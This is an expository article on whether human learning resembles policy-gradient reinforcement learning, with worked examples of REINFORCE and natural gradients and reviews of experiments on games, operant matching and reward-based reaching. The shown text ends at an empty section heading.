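# Does human learning resemble policy-gradient reinforcement learning?

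## How policy-gradient learning works and what it would mean for people to learn this way

Policy-gradient methods are algorithms for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behavior. The agent follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A policy-gradient method changes the policy's parameters slightly in the direction that increases the agent's expected reward. Engineers use these methods to teach robots motor skills, and some psychologists and neuroscientists think that people and animals learn in much the same way.

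The idea that people learn by following a gradient is older than policy-gradient algorithms. Barto (2003), in *Reinforcement Learning in Motor Control*, traces it to the Russian physiologist Nikolai Bernstein, who in 1967 described the learning of movements as an active search by "gradient extrapolation". In Bernstein's account, people use what they learned from earlier attempts to choose the next one, rather than trying movements at random.

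Whether people learn this way also matters outside psychology, because some methods for inferring what a person wants assume that they do. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward an agent pursues from its behaviour, and it normally requires an agent that is already good at the task. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) proposes a method called LOGEL, in which an observer watches an agent that is still improving and looks for the reward that would best explain the improvements if the agent were taking gradient steps. The paper justifies applying LOGEL to people in a single clause, which cites one reference for "some evidence" that human learning resembles a gradient-based method. If people learn in another way, the observer may infer goals that they do not have.

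### From expected return to REINFORCE

The quantity that a policy-gradient learner climbs is its expected return, the average total reward that its policy earns. When rewards arrive over many steps, researchers usually discount the later ones:

J(θ) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, E for an average over everything that chance might bring, and γ for a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. Many laboratory tasks are simpler than this, with one action and one reward per trial, and then the expected return is just the average reward:

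J(θ) = Σ π(a) r(a)

where π(a) is the probability that the policy gives to action a, and the sum runs over all actions.

The policy gradient, ∇J, is the direction in parameter space in which J rises fastest. Computing it looks impossible at first, since the learner does not know what the actions it has not tried would have paid. A small piece of calculus gets round this. The rewards themselves do not depend on θ, so

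∇J = Σ r(a) ∇π(a)

The slope of a logarithm is the slope of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so ∇π(a) = π(a) ∇log π(a). Substituting this in,

∇J = Σ π(a) r(a) ∇log π(a) = E[ r ∇log π(a) ]

Each term is now weighted by π(a), which is how often the learner takes that action. The gradient is therefore an average over the learner's own experience, and each trial gives one noisy sample of it.

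One refinement makes the sample far less noisy. Probabilities always sum to 1, so Σ ∇π(a) = 0, and it follows that the learner can subtract any number b from the reward without changing the average, provided b does not depend on the action just taken. The resulting rule is

Δθ = α (r − b) ∇log π(a)

with α a learning rate. This is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced for networks of randomly firing units. The number b is the baseline. If b is the reward the learner expected, then r − b is the reward prediction error, positive when things went better than expected and negative when they went worse. Suppose that one action pays 100 and another pays 101. Without a baseline the learner strongly reinforces whichever it happens to try, and only the small difference in the size of the push favours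 the better one. With a baseline of 100.5 the worse action loses probability and the better one gains it.

Williams proved that the average update never points in a direction that reduces expected reward, and that with a single learning rate for all parameters it equals α∇J, the learning rate times the gradient of expected reward. An individual update can still reduce expected reward, and a simple two-action version of the rule always has some chance of settling permanently on the worse action, even though its average update favors the better one. So a person who sometimes changes for the worse, or who settles into a bad habit, could still be learning this way. Williams also found that the rule was generally very slow, even when it worked.

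In tasks with several steps, the rule uses the return, meaning all the reward that follows the action, in place of the reward r. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, stress that a learner who uses only the immediate reward will generally arrive at a suboptimal policy. The immediate reward and the return are the same in bandit tasks, where a person chooses repeatedly among options with immediate payoffs. Psychologists use bandit tasks so often that, in Fox and Loewenstein's view, it is easy to forget they are a special case.

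### What the rule does to a movement and to a choice

Take a person who reaches for a target out of sight and hears only how well the reach went. A convenient policy for this is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with a mean μ (the aim) and a standard deviation σ (the spread of the reaches around the aim). Modellers often adjust log σ instead of σ, because σ has to stay positive and its logarithm does not. Differentiating the log-probability gives

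Δμ = α (r − b) (a − μ) / σ²

Δlog σ = α (r − b) [ (a − μ)² / σ² − 1 ]

Suppose the aim is 0°, the standard deviation 2°, the learning rate 0.4 and the baseline 0.5. The person reaches to 3° and receives a reward of 1. The prediction error is 0.5, so the aim moves by 0.4 × 0.5 × 3/4 = 0.15° towards the successful reach. The log standard deviation rises by 0.4 × 0.5 × (9/4 − 1) = 0.25, which widens the spread from 2° to about 2.57°. If the same reach had received no reward, the aim would have moved 0.15° the other way and the spread would have shrunk to about 1.56°.

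A good result far from the aim widens the spread, because it suggests that better actions lie further out, while a good result close to the aim narrows it. A rewarded reach to 1°, for example, would have cut the spread to about 1.72°. As Williams pointed out, bad results have the opposite effects, and since roughly two-thirds of samples from a bell curve fall within one standard deviation of the mean, a learner whose aim is already at a peak in reward will gradually become more consistent. This is one reason the rule appeals to researchers who study motor skill, since practice typically makes people less variable as well as more accurate.

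To apply the rule, a person has to register a − μ, which is how far a particular reach strayed from the aim. Some of this variability is exploration, which the learner can sense and learn from. The rest is motor noise, which arises somewhere between the intention and the hand and which the learner can't sense well enough to use. An experimenter who measures only the hand's movement sees the sum of the two.

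For a choice between discrete options the usual policy is a softmax. Each option k has a preference h, and its probability is proportional to exp(h). REINFORCE then becomes

Δh = α (r − b) (1 − π) for the chosen option

Δh = −α (r − b) π for every other option

where π is the option's own probability before the choice. McGill University's *Lecture 13* (2026) presents this as the gradient-bandit algorithm, with the running average of past rewards as the baseline. With two equally likely options and the same numbers as before, a rewarded choice raises one preference by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1, which takes the probability of repeating the choice from 0.50 to about 0.55. Surprising choices count for more. If the person had picked an option with a probability of only 0.1, its preference would have risen by 0.18. For an option with a probability of 0.9 the rise would have been 0.02.

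The preferences don't estimate anything. A preference of 3 doesn't mean that the option gives a reward of 3, and adding 10 to every preference leaves the probabilities unchanged.

### Which gradient?

The direction in which reward rises fastest depends on how one measures the length of a step, so using a gradient involves choosing a measure, even if the choice is unstated. The plain gradient measures steps in whatever parameters the modeller happened to use. Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function*, compare this to a mountaineer who climbs at right angles to the contour lines on a map. On a sheared map, the same rule gives a different route, though both routes reach the summit.

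A change of units alone can distort the update. If the person in the reaching example stored angles in radians and kept the learning rate at 0.4, the aim would move by 8.6 radians, well over a full turn, instead of 0.15°. The learning rate has unstated units, so the modeller has to convert it too.

Kakade (2002), in *A Natural Policy Gradient*, removed most of this arbitrariness by measuring a step by how much it changes the policy's action probabilities. The yardstick is the Fisher information matrix,

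F = E[ ∇log π(a) ∇log π(a)ᵀ ]

averaged over the situations the agent meets, and the natural gradient is F⁻¹∇J. For the bell-curve policy the entry for the aim is 1/σ² and the entry for log σ is 2. The natural step for the aim is therefore α(r − b)(a − μ), or 0.6° in the worked trial, in any unit of angle. The step for log σ halves to 0.125.

Surace and colleagues use a bell curve to show that gradient descent takes different paths depending on whether one describes the spread by its standard deviation, its variance or its precision (one over the variance). The same thing happens on the single trial above, where the spread starts at 2°:

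| Parameter that the learner adjusts | Spread after a plain gradient step | Spread after a natural gradient step |
|---|---|---|
| log σ | 2.57° | 2.27° |
| σ | 2.13° | 2.25° |
| variance, σ² | 2.01° | 2.24° |
| precision, 1/σ² | none (precision would fall below zero) | 2.31° |

The plain gradient steps range from almost no change to an impossible value, while the natural gradient steps are nearly the same. Their remaining differences vanish as the steps get smaller.

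The choice also affects learning over long periods of practice. In a two-state problem that Kakade simulated, the plain gradient weighted learning in each state by how often the agent visited it, so the agent improved quickly in the state it already visited most and almost stopped learning about the more rewarding one. The natural gradient reached the best policy about ten million times sooner. *Reinforcement learning of motor skills with policy gradients* (2008) reports a smaller advantage on motor tasks, where a natural-gradient method beat earlier algorithms by at least a factor of ten. It also applies the method to a robot arm learning to hit a baseball.

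The claim that people learn by following the gradient of reward does not by itself predict any particular change in behaviour. Surace and colleagues describe such a proposal as a family of learning rules, one for each way of measuring distance, and a theorist has to choose one on independent grounds or estimate it from data.

### Three claims, and the evidence each one needs

People who liken human learning to policy-gradient learning may be making any of three quite different claims, about improvement, the update rule or synapses.

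**The improvement claim**, that practice raises a person's expected reward on average, is very weak. Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, proved that a wide class of learning rules that improve a score amount to gradient steps in some geometry. Let y be the direction of steepest improvement and g the change the learner actually made. If the angle between them is less than 90°, there is always a symmetric, positive definite matrix M for which g = M⁻¹y, so g is a steepest step when M is used to measure distance. The proof assumes small or continuous changes. It also covers learners who get worse for a while and then recover, because they still improve on a suitable average.

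Shoji and colleagues call any such step a natural gradient, which is much looser than Kakade's usage, where the policy determines the metric. They derive M from the change it describes, and M can differ at every moment, so it doesn't limit what the learner will do next. They do offer a way to measure the resemblance. For the M that stretches all directions most evenly, the ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest is (1 + |sin ψ|)/(1 − |sin ψ|), where ψ is the angle between g and y. This ratio is 1 for a learner who follows the plain gradient, about 14 at 60° and about 130 at 80°. To calculate it for a person, an experimenter would first have to know the parameters and the reward.

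A learning curve is enough evidence for the claim that people earn more reward with practice. Practice that reliably lowered the reward a person is trying to earn would be evidence against it.

**The update-rule claim** is that the change from one trial to the next follows REINFORCE or a close variant, such as its natural-gradient version. This claim makes specific predictions that could prove false. The shift in a person's aim should be proportional to the reward prediction error multiplied by the action's deviation from the aim, so doubling either should double the shift, and a disappointing result should push the aim away from the action just taken. The change in the spread should depend on the squared deviation. Knowing which side of the target the hand landed on should affect learning only through the reward.

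To test whether people learn this way, experimenters need trial-by-trial records from tasks in which they control the reward separately from the visible error. They then need to compare how well policy-gradient learning and other learning rules fit those records. Matching the average learning curve is not enough, since many rules produce curves of the same shape. The test is harder because experimenters can't observe a participant's aim directly and have to estimate it from movements that mix exploration with motor noise.

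LOGEL depends on something close to the update-rule claim, averaged over many trials. Ramponi and colleagues assume that the learner's parameters move along the policy gradient from one batch of behaviour to the next, in a policy whose form the observer chooses. A learner who followed a gradient in other parameters would break that assumption.

**The synaptic claim** is that the brain carries out the rule at the connections between neurons, which is plausible in outline. In the networks that Williams studied, every unit receives the same reward signal and combines it with a record of its own recent input and output. Barto notes that the brain has diffuse pathways that could broadcast such a signal, and that dopamine may serve as this signal at the connections from the cortex to the striatum, a deep brain region important for action.

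*Frozen algorithms* calculates that the updates of simple reward-only rules line up less well with the true gradient as the number of synapses grows, so more of the individual changes are harmful. It also points out that any rule that reduces error, even one that never computes a gradient, must on average change synapses in a direction that lowers error. Finding that synapses change in a helpful direction therefore shows only that learning reduces error, not that the brain computes a gradient.

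A successful gradient model also doesn't establish how the brain itself learns. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* successfully used gradient descent to model how a visual area in monkeys changed after training with objects. The paper treats gradient descent as a way to calculate how a system should change, and leaves open whether the biological mechanism resembles it. Supporting the claim about synapses would require recordings of synaptic change, and experiments that alter the reward signal or the local activity and check that the synapses respond to the product of the two.

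With plain gradients, the synaptic claim generally does not imply the update-rule claim. *Natural-gradient learning for spiking neurons* shows that when synaptic weights are described in new coordinates, the plain-gradient step picks up an extra factor, the square of the slope that links the two descriptions. The same algebra applies to synapses and behaviour, so if a person's aim depends on a synaptic weight through a curved function, a plain gradient step in the weight is not a plain gradient step in the aim.

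### The rival accounts

Barto argued that no single paradigm covers motor learning and that several kinds of learning probably work together, in proportions that vary with the task and the stage of development. The same person may therefore learn in all of the competing ways described below, and an experiment usually measures which one dominates under its conditions.

In value-based learning, the learner estimates how much reward each action brings and chooses by comparing the estimates. A common version changes the estimate for the chosen option by α(r − Q), where Q is the current estimate, and feeds the estimates into a softmax. This closely resembles the policy-gradient rule for choices, and on many tasks the two behave alike. They differ when an option gives exactly the reward the person has learned to expect from it. For example, a poor option might reliably give 0.4 while the person's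 average reward is 0.5. A value-based learner's estimate stays the same after choosing that option, whereas a policy-gradient learner with the average as baseline lowers its preference for the option every time. Fox and Loewenstein object to describing policy-gradient learning as free of value, as some of its advocates do, because the learner still has to evaluate how well an action turned out. It does not, however, keep a lasting table of values to consult when it acts.

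**Error-based learning.** A person who sees a dart land 3° to the right of the bullseye knows which way to correct and by how much. An error-based learner moves the aim a fraction of that distance to the left, without having to try alternatives. The standard example is implicit adaptation, the recalibration of movement that happens without intention and often without awareness. The learner sees the error as a distance in space but has to correct it by changing muscle commands, which Barto describes as the distal error problem. A learner can solve it with an internal model of how commands move the arm, and then it learns more from each attempt than a reinforcement learner does. The reinforcement learner needs no such model but needs more practice. Barto discusses an artificial controller that learned six parameters of a simulated arm's reaches from a score alone, and it took a few thousand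 movements to become reasonably accurate.

A planner learns a model of the world, which predicts what each action leads to, and uses it to compare consequences before acting. A driver who knows the town takes another route as soon as she discovers that a road is closed. A driver with only a REINFORCE-style policy would have to run into the closure several times before the habit of turning there wore off. Sudden, sensible changes in behaviour in response to information, before any new reward has arrived, are therefore evidence of planning. People can also often learn about a change by being told, which gives them information without a reward.

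Someone may remember what worked last time and repeat it, or follow a rule of thumb such as "stay after a win, switch after a loss". In the two-option example above, REINFORCE raised the chance of repeating a rewarded choice from 0.50 to 0.55, whereas a person following this rule repeats it every time. People can also try things out without choosing at random. Williams assumed random variation for his own algorithms, but noted that a learner can also search systematically. A person who tries each key on a ring in turn is searching this way. If many people do this and find the right key at different moments, their averaged results still form a smooth learning curve.

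## The 2014 review behind the claim, and its studies of games and matching

Ramponi and colleagues say there is "some evidence" that people learn by something like a gradient method, citing a six-page review, *Reinforcement learning and human behavior* by Shteingart and Loewenstein (2014). The review covers operant learning, in which people and animals change their behaviour according to its consequences. Most of it concerns value-based learning and the findings that value-based models struggle to explain, including the simple heuristics that some people seem to use. It discusses gradient methods in two paragraphs near the end.

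Shteingart and Loewenstein discuss policy-gradient methods because the standard models assume that a learner already knows which situations and actions matter. A person facing two buttons may not see the task as the experimenter does. She may think that the right button depends on which one she pressed last, or that she is playing against another person. A learner could work out the relevant situations and actions before learning what to do, or learn both together. It could also tune a policy directly, without working them out. Shteingart and Loewenstein consider policy-gradient methods a plausible way to do this, though they add that the learner may get stuck before reaching the best policy.

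Their evidence for this kind of learning comes mostly from animals. They write that direct policy methods have "received some experimental support" in birdsong, where experiments found that adult birds use the natural variability of their songs to adjust them. They also cite a related model that reproduces how rats learn. The only human evidence they cite, and so the only human evidence behind the sentence in the machine-learning paper, is that a model of gradient learning in spiking neurons was consistent with how people learn in two-player games. They write that experimental evidence for gradient learning at individual synapses "awaits future experiments".

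### People's play and a policy-gradient network

That study is Friedrich and Senn (2012), *Spike-based Decision Learning of Nash Equilibria in Two-Player Games*. Friedrich and Senn simulated a network of neurons and compared its play with other researchers' records of people playing blackjack and a game between an employer and an employee.

The combined output of 100 model neurons determines each of the network's decisions. After the reward arrives, each connection changes by the product of four quantities: the reward prediction error, a signal about what the whole population decided, a marker for whether the neuron itself fired, and a trace of recent activity at the connection. The trace is the slope of the log-probability of the neuron's output, which plays the same role as ∇log π in REINFORCE. Friedrich and Senn proved that the rule increases expected reward as long as the opponent's strategy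 stays fixed. Real opponents also learn, so treating their strategy as fixed is an approximation, but Friedrich and Senn argue that people probably make it too.

The blackjack result is weak evidence. People who know the rules already draw on low hands and stop on high ones, whereas the network needed thousands of games to learn that 19 is more than 12. Friedrich and Senn therefore set its initial connections so that it began by playing as people do. After 880 games against a croupier who always stopped at 15, the network and the people were both playing slightly more cautiously, so the model only had to reproduce this small shift. In Friedrich and Senn's other blackjack simulations, a value-based learner did about as well as the network.

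The second game distinguishes the models better. An employee chooses whether to work or shirk, and an employer chooses whether to inspect. Working always earns the employee 0.5. Shirking earns 1 if the employer doesn't inspect and 0 if the employer does. Each inspection costs the employer an amount i. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, the employer inspects half the time and the employee shirks with probability i. The inspection cost stayed fixed within each block of 150 rounds, and people's rate of shirking moved towards the equilibrium during each block without reaching it.

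Friedrich and Senn adjusted each model to fit the average human data as closely as possible. The errors below are the square roots of the mean squared errors they report, so an error of 0.05 means the model's shirking rate typically differed from people's by five percentage points.

| Model | Parameters adjusted | Typical error in shirking rate | Typical error in employee's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
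| Policy-gradient network | 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Value-based learner with softmax | 2 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Basic Roth–Erev rule | 1 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Extended Roth–Erev rule | 3 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Under the basic Roth–Erev rule, each reward adds to the learner's propensity to repeat the action that earned it. The extended version adds forgetting and credits some of the reward to the other action. In 1998, the economists Erev and Roth found that these rules approximate people's play in many games. Friedrich and Senn acknowledge that nobody had tested whether their network would outperform the rules in those other games.

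At equilibrium, shirking and working both have an average payoff of 0.5 for the employee, so a value-based learner with accurate estimates values them equally, and a softmax chooses each half the time. But if i is 0.9, the employee should shirk nine times out of ten. A policy-gradient learner can do this because its preferences do not have to equal payoffs. In simulations of 5,000 rounds per block, the networks' average behaviour came close to equilibrium, while the value-based learners stuck to one action.

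However, people played only 150 rounds per block, and at that length the two models' errors in the shirking rate differ by about two percentage points. The models differ most in a range for which Friedrich and Senn had no human data. They also fitted only averages and did not test whether each person's next choice depended on the last reward as the gradient rule predicts.

The fit shows even less about synapses. Friedrich and Senn found that a single spiking neuron learned too slowly to match people, and concluded that a whole population of neurons was needed. But they also report that a much simpler model, with one on-off neuron and a covariance-based rule, could fit the same human data. If models this different both fit, we can't tell from people's choices which one the brain uses.

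### Pairs of people in movement games

*Nash equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions explained by Q-learning with intrinsic costs* (Lindig-León, Schmid and Braun, 2021) later compared policy-gradient and value-based learning directly. Pairs of people sat side by side, and each pushed a robotic handle towards a target bar. A force resisted the push, and its strength depended on how far left or right both players' handles were. Each player felt only the force on their own hand and couldn't see where the other player was. The experimenters arranged the forces to reproduce the prisoner's dilemma and two versions of matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. They reshuffled the payoffs every 40 trials so that people had to keep learning. Sixteen people played the matching-pennies games, and the prisoner's dilemma data came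 from another sixteen in an earlier experiment.

Lindig-León and colleagues first reduced each movement to a choice between the left and right halves of the workspace. Policy-gradient learning and Q-learning, a common value-based method, explained people's behaviour equally well on these data. This is also a problem for the earlier game study, because all its data are two-way choices.

The models differed in how well they matched people's exact positions. The policy-gradient learners usually got the average position right, but in the prisoner's dilemma and the asymmetric version of matching pennies they clustered at the edges of the workspace, which people did not do. In symmetric matching pennies, people tended to move to nearly the same place on consecutive trials, far more than the policy-gradient learners did. Q-learning with an added penalty for departing from previous behaviour fit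 best in all three games.

This is evidence against the policies the experimenters tested more than against policy-gradient learning in general. They started every model with all positions equally likely. From there the reward rises fastest towards the extremes, and they note that a different starting distribution could avoid the problem. Q-learning also needed the added cost, without which its movements in the first two games were too evenly spread. But the same cost did not fix the problem for the policy-gradient learners, so the result still favours value-based learning among the models compared.

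### Covariance learning and the matching law

The review's remaining support comes from a theory of operant matching that Loewenstein, who co-wrote the review, published with Seung in 2006. Operant matching is a regularity, described by the psychologist Richard Herrnstein in 1961, in which an animal divides its choices between options in proportion to the rewards it collects from each. If it gets 20 rewards from one lever and 10 from another, it presses the first lever twice as often. Matching is equivalent to earning the same reward per press on both levers.

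Operant matching is different from probability matching. In probability matching, someone offered two options that give a reward 70% and 30% of the time chooses the first option 70% of the time. That person gets an average of 0.7 rewards per choice from the first option and 0.3 from the second, which violates operant matching.

Loewenstein and Seung proved that matching follows if synapses change according to the covariance between reward and neural activity. *Covariance* here means the average product of two quantities when at least one is measured from its own mean. Let N be 1 when the learner chooses option A and 0 when it chooses B, let p be the probability of choosing A, and let r_A and r_B be the average rewards per choice. Then

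Cov(R, N) = E[RN] − E[R]E[N] = p r_A − p [ p r_A + (1 − p) r_B ] = p(1 − p)(r_A − r_B)

Learning stops when the covariance between choice and reward is zero, which happens if the learner always makes the same choice or if the two options give the same average reward per choice. The matching law holds in both cases, but only trivially in the first. *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila* applies the theory to fruit flies and reports that a model of the mushroom body, a learning centre in the fly's brain, produced matching only with a covariance-based rule.

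Covariance learning is closely related to policy gradients. For a softmax choice between two options, the slope of the log-probability of the choice with respect to the preference for A over B is N − p. If the learner uses only the immediate reward, the average REINFORCE step is therefore proportional to the covariance above. Friedrich and Senn describe their own gradient rule as a special case of covariance learning.

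Other covariance rules do not always follow the gradient. When Friedrich and Senn replaced the trace in their network with the neuron's deviation from its average output, most simulated games ended with both players locked into fixed choices away from the equilibrium. The altered rule did not take each connection's input into account, so with inputs coded as +1 or −1, it changed the connections with negative inputs in the wrong direction. Coding the inputs as 0 or 1 avoids this problem. With a single on-off neuron and an unchanging input, the rule changes the choice probability exactly as REINFORCE would, apart from the learning rate. The simpler model that also fitted people's shirking was this single-neuron version.

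Covariance-based learning also faces a biological difficulty. A synapse has to subtract an average to compute a covariance, and *Robustness of Learning That Is Based on Covariance-Driven Synaptic Plasticity* argues that real synapses are unlikely to subtract all of it. The remainder would keep strengthening the connection, possibly until it reached its limit.

### When matching earns less

The covariance rule considers only the immediate reward, so it is open to Fox and Loewenstein's warning about learners who ignore later rewards.

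Suppose that a forager chooses each day between fishing and picking berries from a bush. Fishing always brings in 4 units of food. The bush gives 10 if she left it alone the day before, but only 2 if she picked it then. If she visits the bush with probability p each day, an average visit yields 10(1 − p) + 2p = 10 − 8p, and her average daily food is

p(10 − 8p) + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p − 8p²

| Probability of picking berries | Food per visit to the bush | Food per day of fishing | Average food per day |
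|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 4 | 4 |
| 0.375 | 7 | 4 | 5.125 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A covariance learner visits the bush more often as long as a visit yields more than a day's fishing, so it settles at a visit probability of 0.75, where both yield 4. This is matching, and it earns no more than fishing every day would. Visiting the bush with probability 0.375 would bring in 28% more food than either.

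The covariance rule goes wrong because it responds to the difference between the immediate yields, 6 − 8p, instead of the slope of the average daily food, 6 − 16p. The missing −8p is the effect of today's visit on tomorrow's food. The bush will yield 8 units less if she returns tomorrow, which she does with probability p. At the matching point the true slope is −6, so a learner following the gradient of expected return would choose berries less often. REINFORCE would do this if the forager credited each choice with the next day's food as well as the same day's.

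Matching is therefore evidence for a rule that resembles policy-gradient learning in how it uses immediate rewards. The full claim requires people to follow the gradient of their long-run return, and a person who kept matching on a schedule like the forager's would not be doing that. She could still be following the gradient of a different return. If she cared only about today's food, her discount factor would be 0 and she would be right to stop at matching. An observer who saw her pick berries three days out of four would need to know how much she cared about future food before concluding that she had learned badly.

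The outcome also depends on what she treats as a situation, the point Shteingart and Loewenstein make about people in laboratory tasks. If she noticed that yesterday's choice mattered, she could learn one probability for days after fishing and another for days after berry-picking. The immediate reward would then be enough to guide her, because picking berries yields 10 units and fishing 4 on a day after fishing, while fishing yields 4 and picking berries 2 on a day after berry-picking. She would learn to alternate and would average 7 units a day, more than she could get with any single fixed probability.

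Many demonstrations of matching come from variable-interval schedules, in which rewards become available after unpredictable delays. *Adaptive learning and decision-making under uncertainty by metaplastic synapses* explains that the best behaviour on such a schedule is a fixed sequence of choices, but that a learner that chooses at random with fixed probabilities does best by matching. Such a learner would therefore end up matching whether it used only the immediate reward or followed the full gradient. To tell the two apart, experimenters need schedules on which matching earns less reward than other fixed probabilities would.

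## Learning to reach when told only hit or miss

In most experiments so far, people chose between two options. A person learning a movement has a range of directions and shapes to choose from and has to discover which way to change. Experimenters study this by hiding the person's hand, secretly moving the region that counts as a hit, and revealing only whether each reach succeeded. A miss doesn't show whether the hand went too far left or right. Error-based learning therefore has no visible error to correct, and the person can find which direction increases reward only by trying different reaches.

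### Hidden targets and hidden slopes

Izawa and Shadmehr (2011), in *Learning from Sensory and Reward Prediction Errors during Motor Adaptation*, had people hold the handle of a robotic arm under a screen and quickly push it through a target 10 cm away. Every 40 reaches, the experimenters rotated the rewarded direction by another 1°, up to 8°. Seven people found out only whether they had hit the target, which exploded on the screen after a hit. Another seven also saw a cursor showing their hand's position with the rotation added. By the end, the reward-only group had changed direction by 7.49° and the cursor group by 7.63°, a difference well within chance.

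The two groups moved alike but had learned different things. The experimenters asked everyone to point with the left hand to where the right hand had just crossed the target area. After training, people in the cursor group pointed 8.8° to the left of the right hand's true position, while the reward-only group showed no significant change. In a second experiment, with 27 people, reward-only learning also carried over less to targets in neighbouring directions. Learning from hits and misses therefore does not seem to be a weak version of the recalibration that a visible error produces.

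The small steps were important because someone who misses every time has no differences in reward to learn from. The target was 6° wide, so each 1° rotation turned only some reaches into misses, and the reward-only group still hit it 76% of the time. Therrien, Wolpert and Bastian (2015), in *Effective reinforcement learning following cerebellar damage requires a balance*, note that people in such tasks sometimes fall so far behind the moving target that they get no rewards and stop adjusting their reaches. A policy-gradient learner would also stop adjusting at that point, because small changes in its reaches would not change the reward.

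In *The gradient of the reinforcement landscape influences sensorimotor learning*, Cashaback, Lao and colleagues (2019) directly varied how steeply the chance of reward changed with the angle of a reach. They scaled this slope to each person's variability, measured beforehand in reaches without feedback. All 80 participants started where a third of reaches were rewarded. For half of them, the chance of reward rose by 22.2 percentage points for each standard deviation their reach shifted in the right direction, up to 100%. For the other half, it rose by 11.1 points, up to 67%. A policy-gradient learner's average step is proportional to the slope, so it should learn about twice as fast on the steeper one.

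Over 350 reaches, people did learn faster on the steep slope. The time constant, the number of reaches needed for about 63% of the eventual change, had a 95% interval of 10.7 to 36.2 on the steep slope and 27.4 to 102.1 on the shallow one. These intervals allow for a twofold difference, but also for much smaller and larger ones. More people also learned at all on the steep slope (37 of 40) than on the shallow one (29 of 40).

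REINFORCE would produce some non-learners too. Let k be the rise in the chance of reward per standard deviation and p the current chance of reward, and suppose that the learner senses all of her variability and uses p as her baseline. Measured in standard deviations, her aim drifts up the slope by αkn on average over n reaches, while the luck of individual trials moves it at random by about α√(n(p(1 − p) − k²)). The drift catches up with the wandering after

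n = [ p(1 − p) − k² ] / k²

reaches. This comes to 3.5 reaches at the start of the steep slope and 17 at the start of the shallow one, so halving the slope makes it take nearly five times as long for the drift to show through.

However, a value-based learner would also learn faster on steep slopes, because the actions there differ more in expected reward and the learner needs fewer samples to detect the difference. Such a speedup therefore doesn't distinguish policy-gradient learning from value-based learning.

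A second experiment started 40 people in a valley between the steep slope and the shallow slope. At the bottom, half of a learner's reaches land on each side, so the two slopes partly cancel, leaving an average slope of (22.2 − 11.1)/2, or about 5.6 points per standard deviation, towards the steep side. This slope is small enough that a few lucky hits on the shallow side can outweigh it. In the end, 26 people climbed the steep slope, five climbed neither, and nine climbed the shallow slope, where they could earn a reward on only 67% of reaches. People whose first success came on the steep slope usually climbed it. Successes on the shallow slope predicted little about which slope a person would climb until about the fifteenth success.

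The nine people on the lower peak had improved from where they started but had not found the better side. Policy-gradient learners get stuck this way, and so do other learners who search only near their current aim.

### Which of the fitted rules are policy gradients?

Cashaback and colleagues explained their results with a rule that learns only from hits. After a hit, the aim moves 40% of the way to where the hand went. After a miss the aim stays put, and the next reach is more variable. The rule for the aim is

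Δμ = 0.4 r (a − μ)

where r is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. This is the natural-gradient version of REINFORCE with a baseline of 0. A person who simply moves towards whatever worked last therefore climbs the same average gradient as one who compares each reward with what she expected, but wanders more on the way. In the calculation above, a baseline of 0 raises the 3.5 reaches to 5.75 and the 17 to 26.

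Cashaback and colleagues also tested the rule on data they had not used to fit it. With the same three parameters, it predicted roughly how many people would climb each side of the valley and reproduced the average reaches of Izawa and Shadmehr's reward-only group. These results show that people don't need a map of all the rewards to behave this way. But Cashaback and colleagues did not fit a value-based model to the same reaches, so we can't tell whether people have such a map.

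Therrien and colleagues used a very similar rule, partly for simplicity. After a hit, the aim moves by the full amount of that reach's exploration, and after a miss it stays the same. Their task adjusted its difficulty to keep the reward rate near 50%, so a hit was generally better than expected and a miss worse, and they saw no need to model expected reward.

Izawa and Shadmehr used an actor–critic model, in which a critic learns to predict reward and an actor uses the prediction error to adjust the movement. Such models are closely related to REINFORCE, because the critic's predictions serve as a baseline. But they also keep learned values, and *Interference and Shaping in Sensorimotor Adaptations with Rewards* classes this one as value-based. The same paper shows that a rule without values can account for Izawa and Shadmehr's results with a single target. At least three different rules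 therefore fit that experiment.

The actor–critic model was part of a larger one that also learned from visible errors. According to its fits, reward accounted for almost none of the learning when people saw the cursor throughout the reach (0.26°, against 7.82° from visible error). It accounted for much more in another group of 11 people who saw the cursor only at the end (3.33°, against 4.53°). *Dissociating error-based and reinforcement-based loss functions during sensorimotor learning* points out that in this task the aim that minimised the error also earned the most hits, which makes it hard to tell how much each signal contributed. The fit also treated all unexplained variation as deliberate search and none of it as motor noise.

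The closest match to REINFORCE is a model that Dhawale and colleagues fitted to rats pressing a joystick. *Pitfalls in quantifying exploration in reward-based motor learning* (van Mastrigt, van der Kooij and Smeets, 2021) puts this model and several others into a common notation. In the rat model, the aim changes by the product of a learning rate, the reward prediction error and the exploration, and the baseline is a running average of past rewards.

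| Model | Aim after a hit | Aim after a miss | Relation to policy gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Izawa and Shadmehr (people) | changes with the prediction error | changes with the prediction error | actor–critic, with a learned baseline |
| Therrien and colleagues (people) | moves by all of the exploration | stays | natural-gradient step with a baseline of 0 |
| Cashaback and colleagues (people) | moves 40% of the way to the reach | stays | natural-gradient step with a baseline of 0, plus a separate rule for variability |
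| Dhawale and colleagues (rats) | moves towards the reach | moves away from the reach | natural-gradient step with a running baseline |

These rules differ most clearly after a miss. Suppose a person with a baseline of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.4 misses with a reach 3° to the right of her aim. The rule from the rat study moves her aim 0.6° to the left, while the rules of Therrien and Cashaback leave it unchanged. To decide between them, an experimenter would have to compare what people do after misses to the left and right of their aim.

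### Several features, one score

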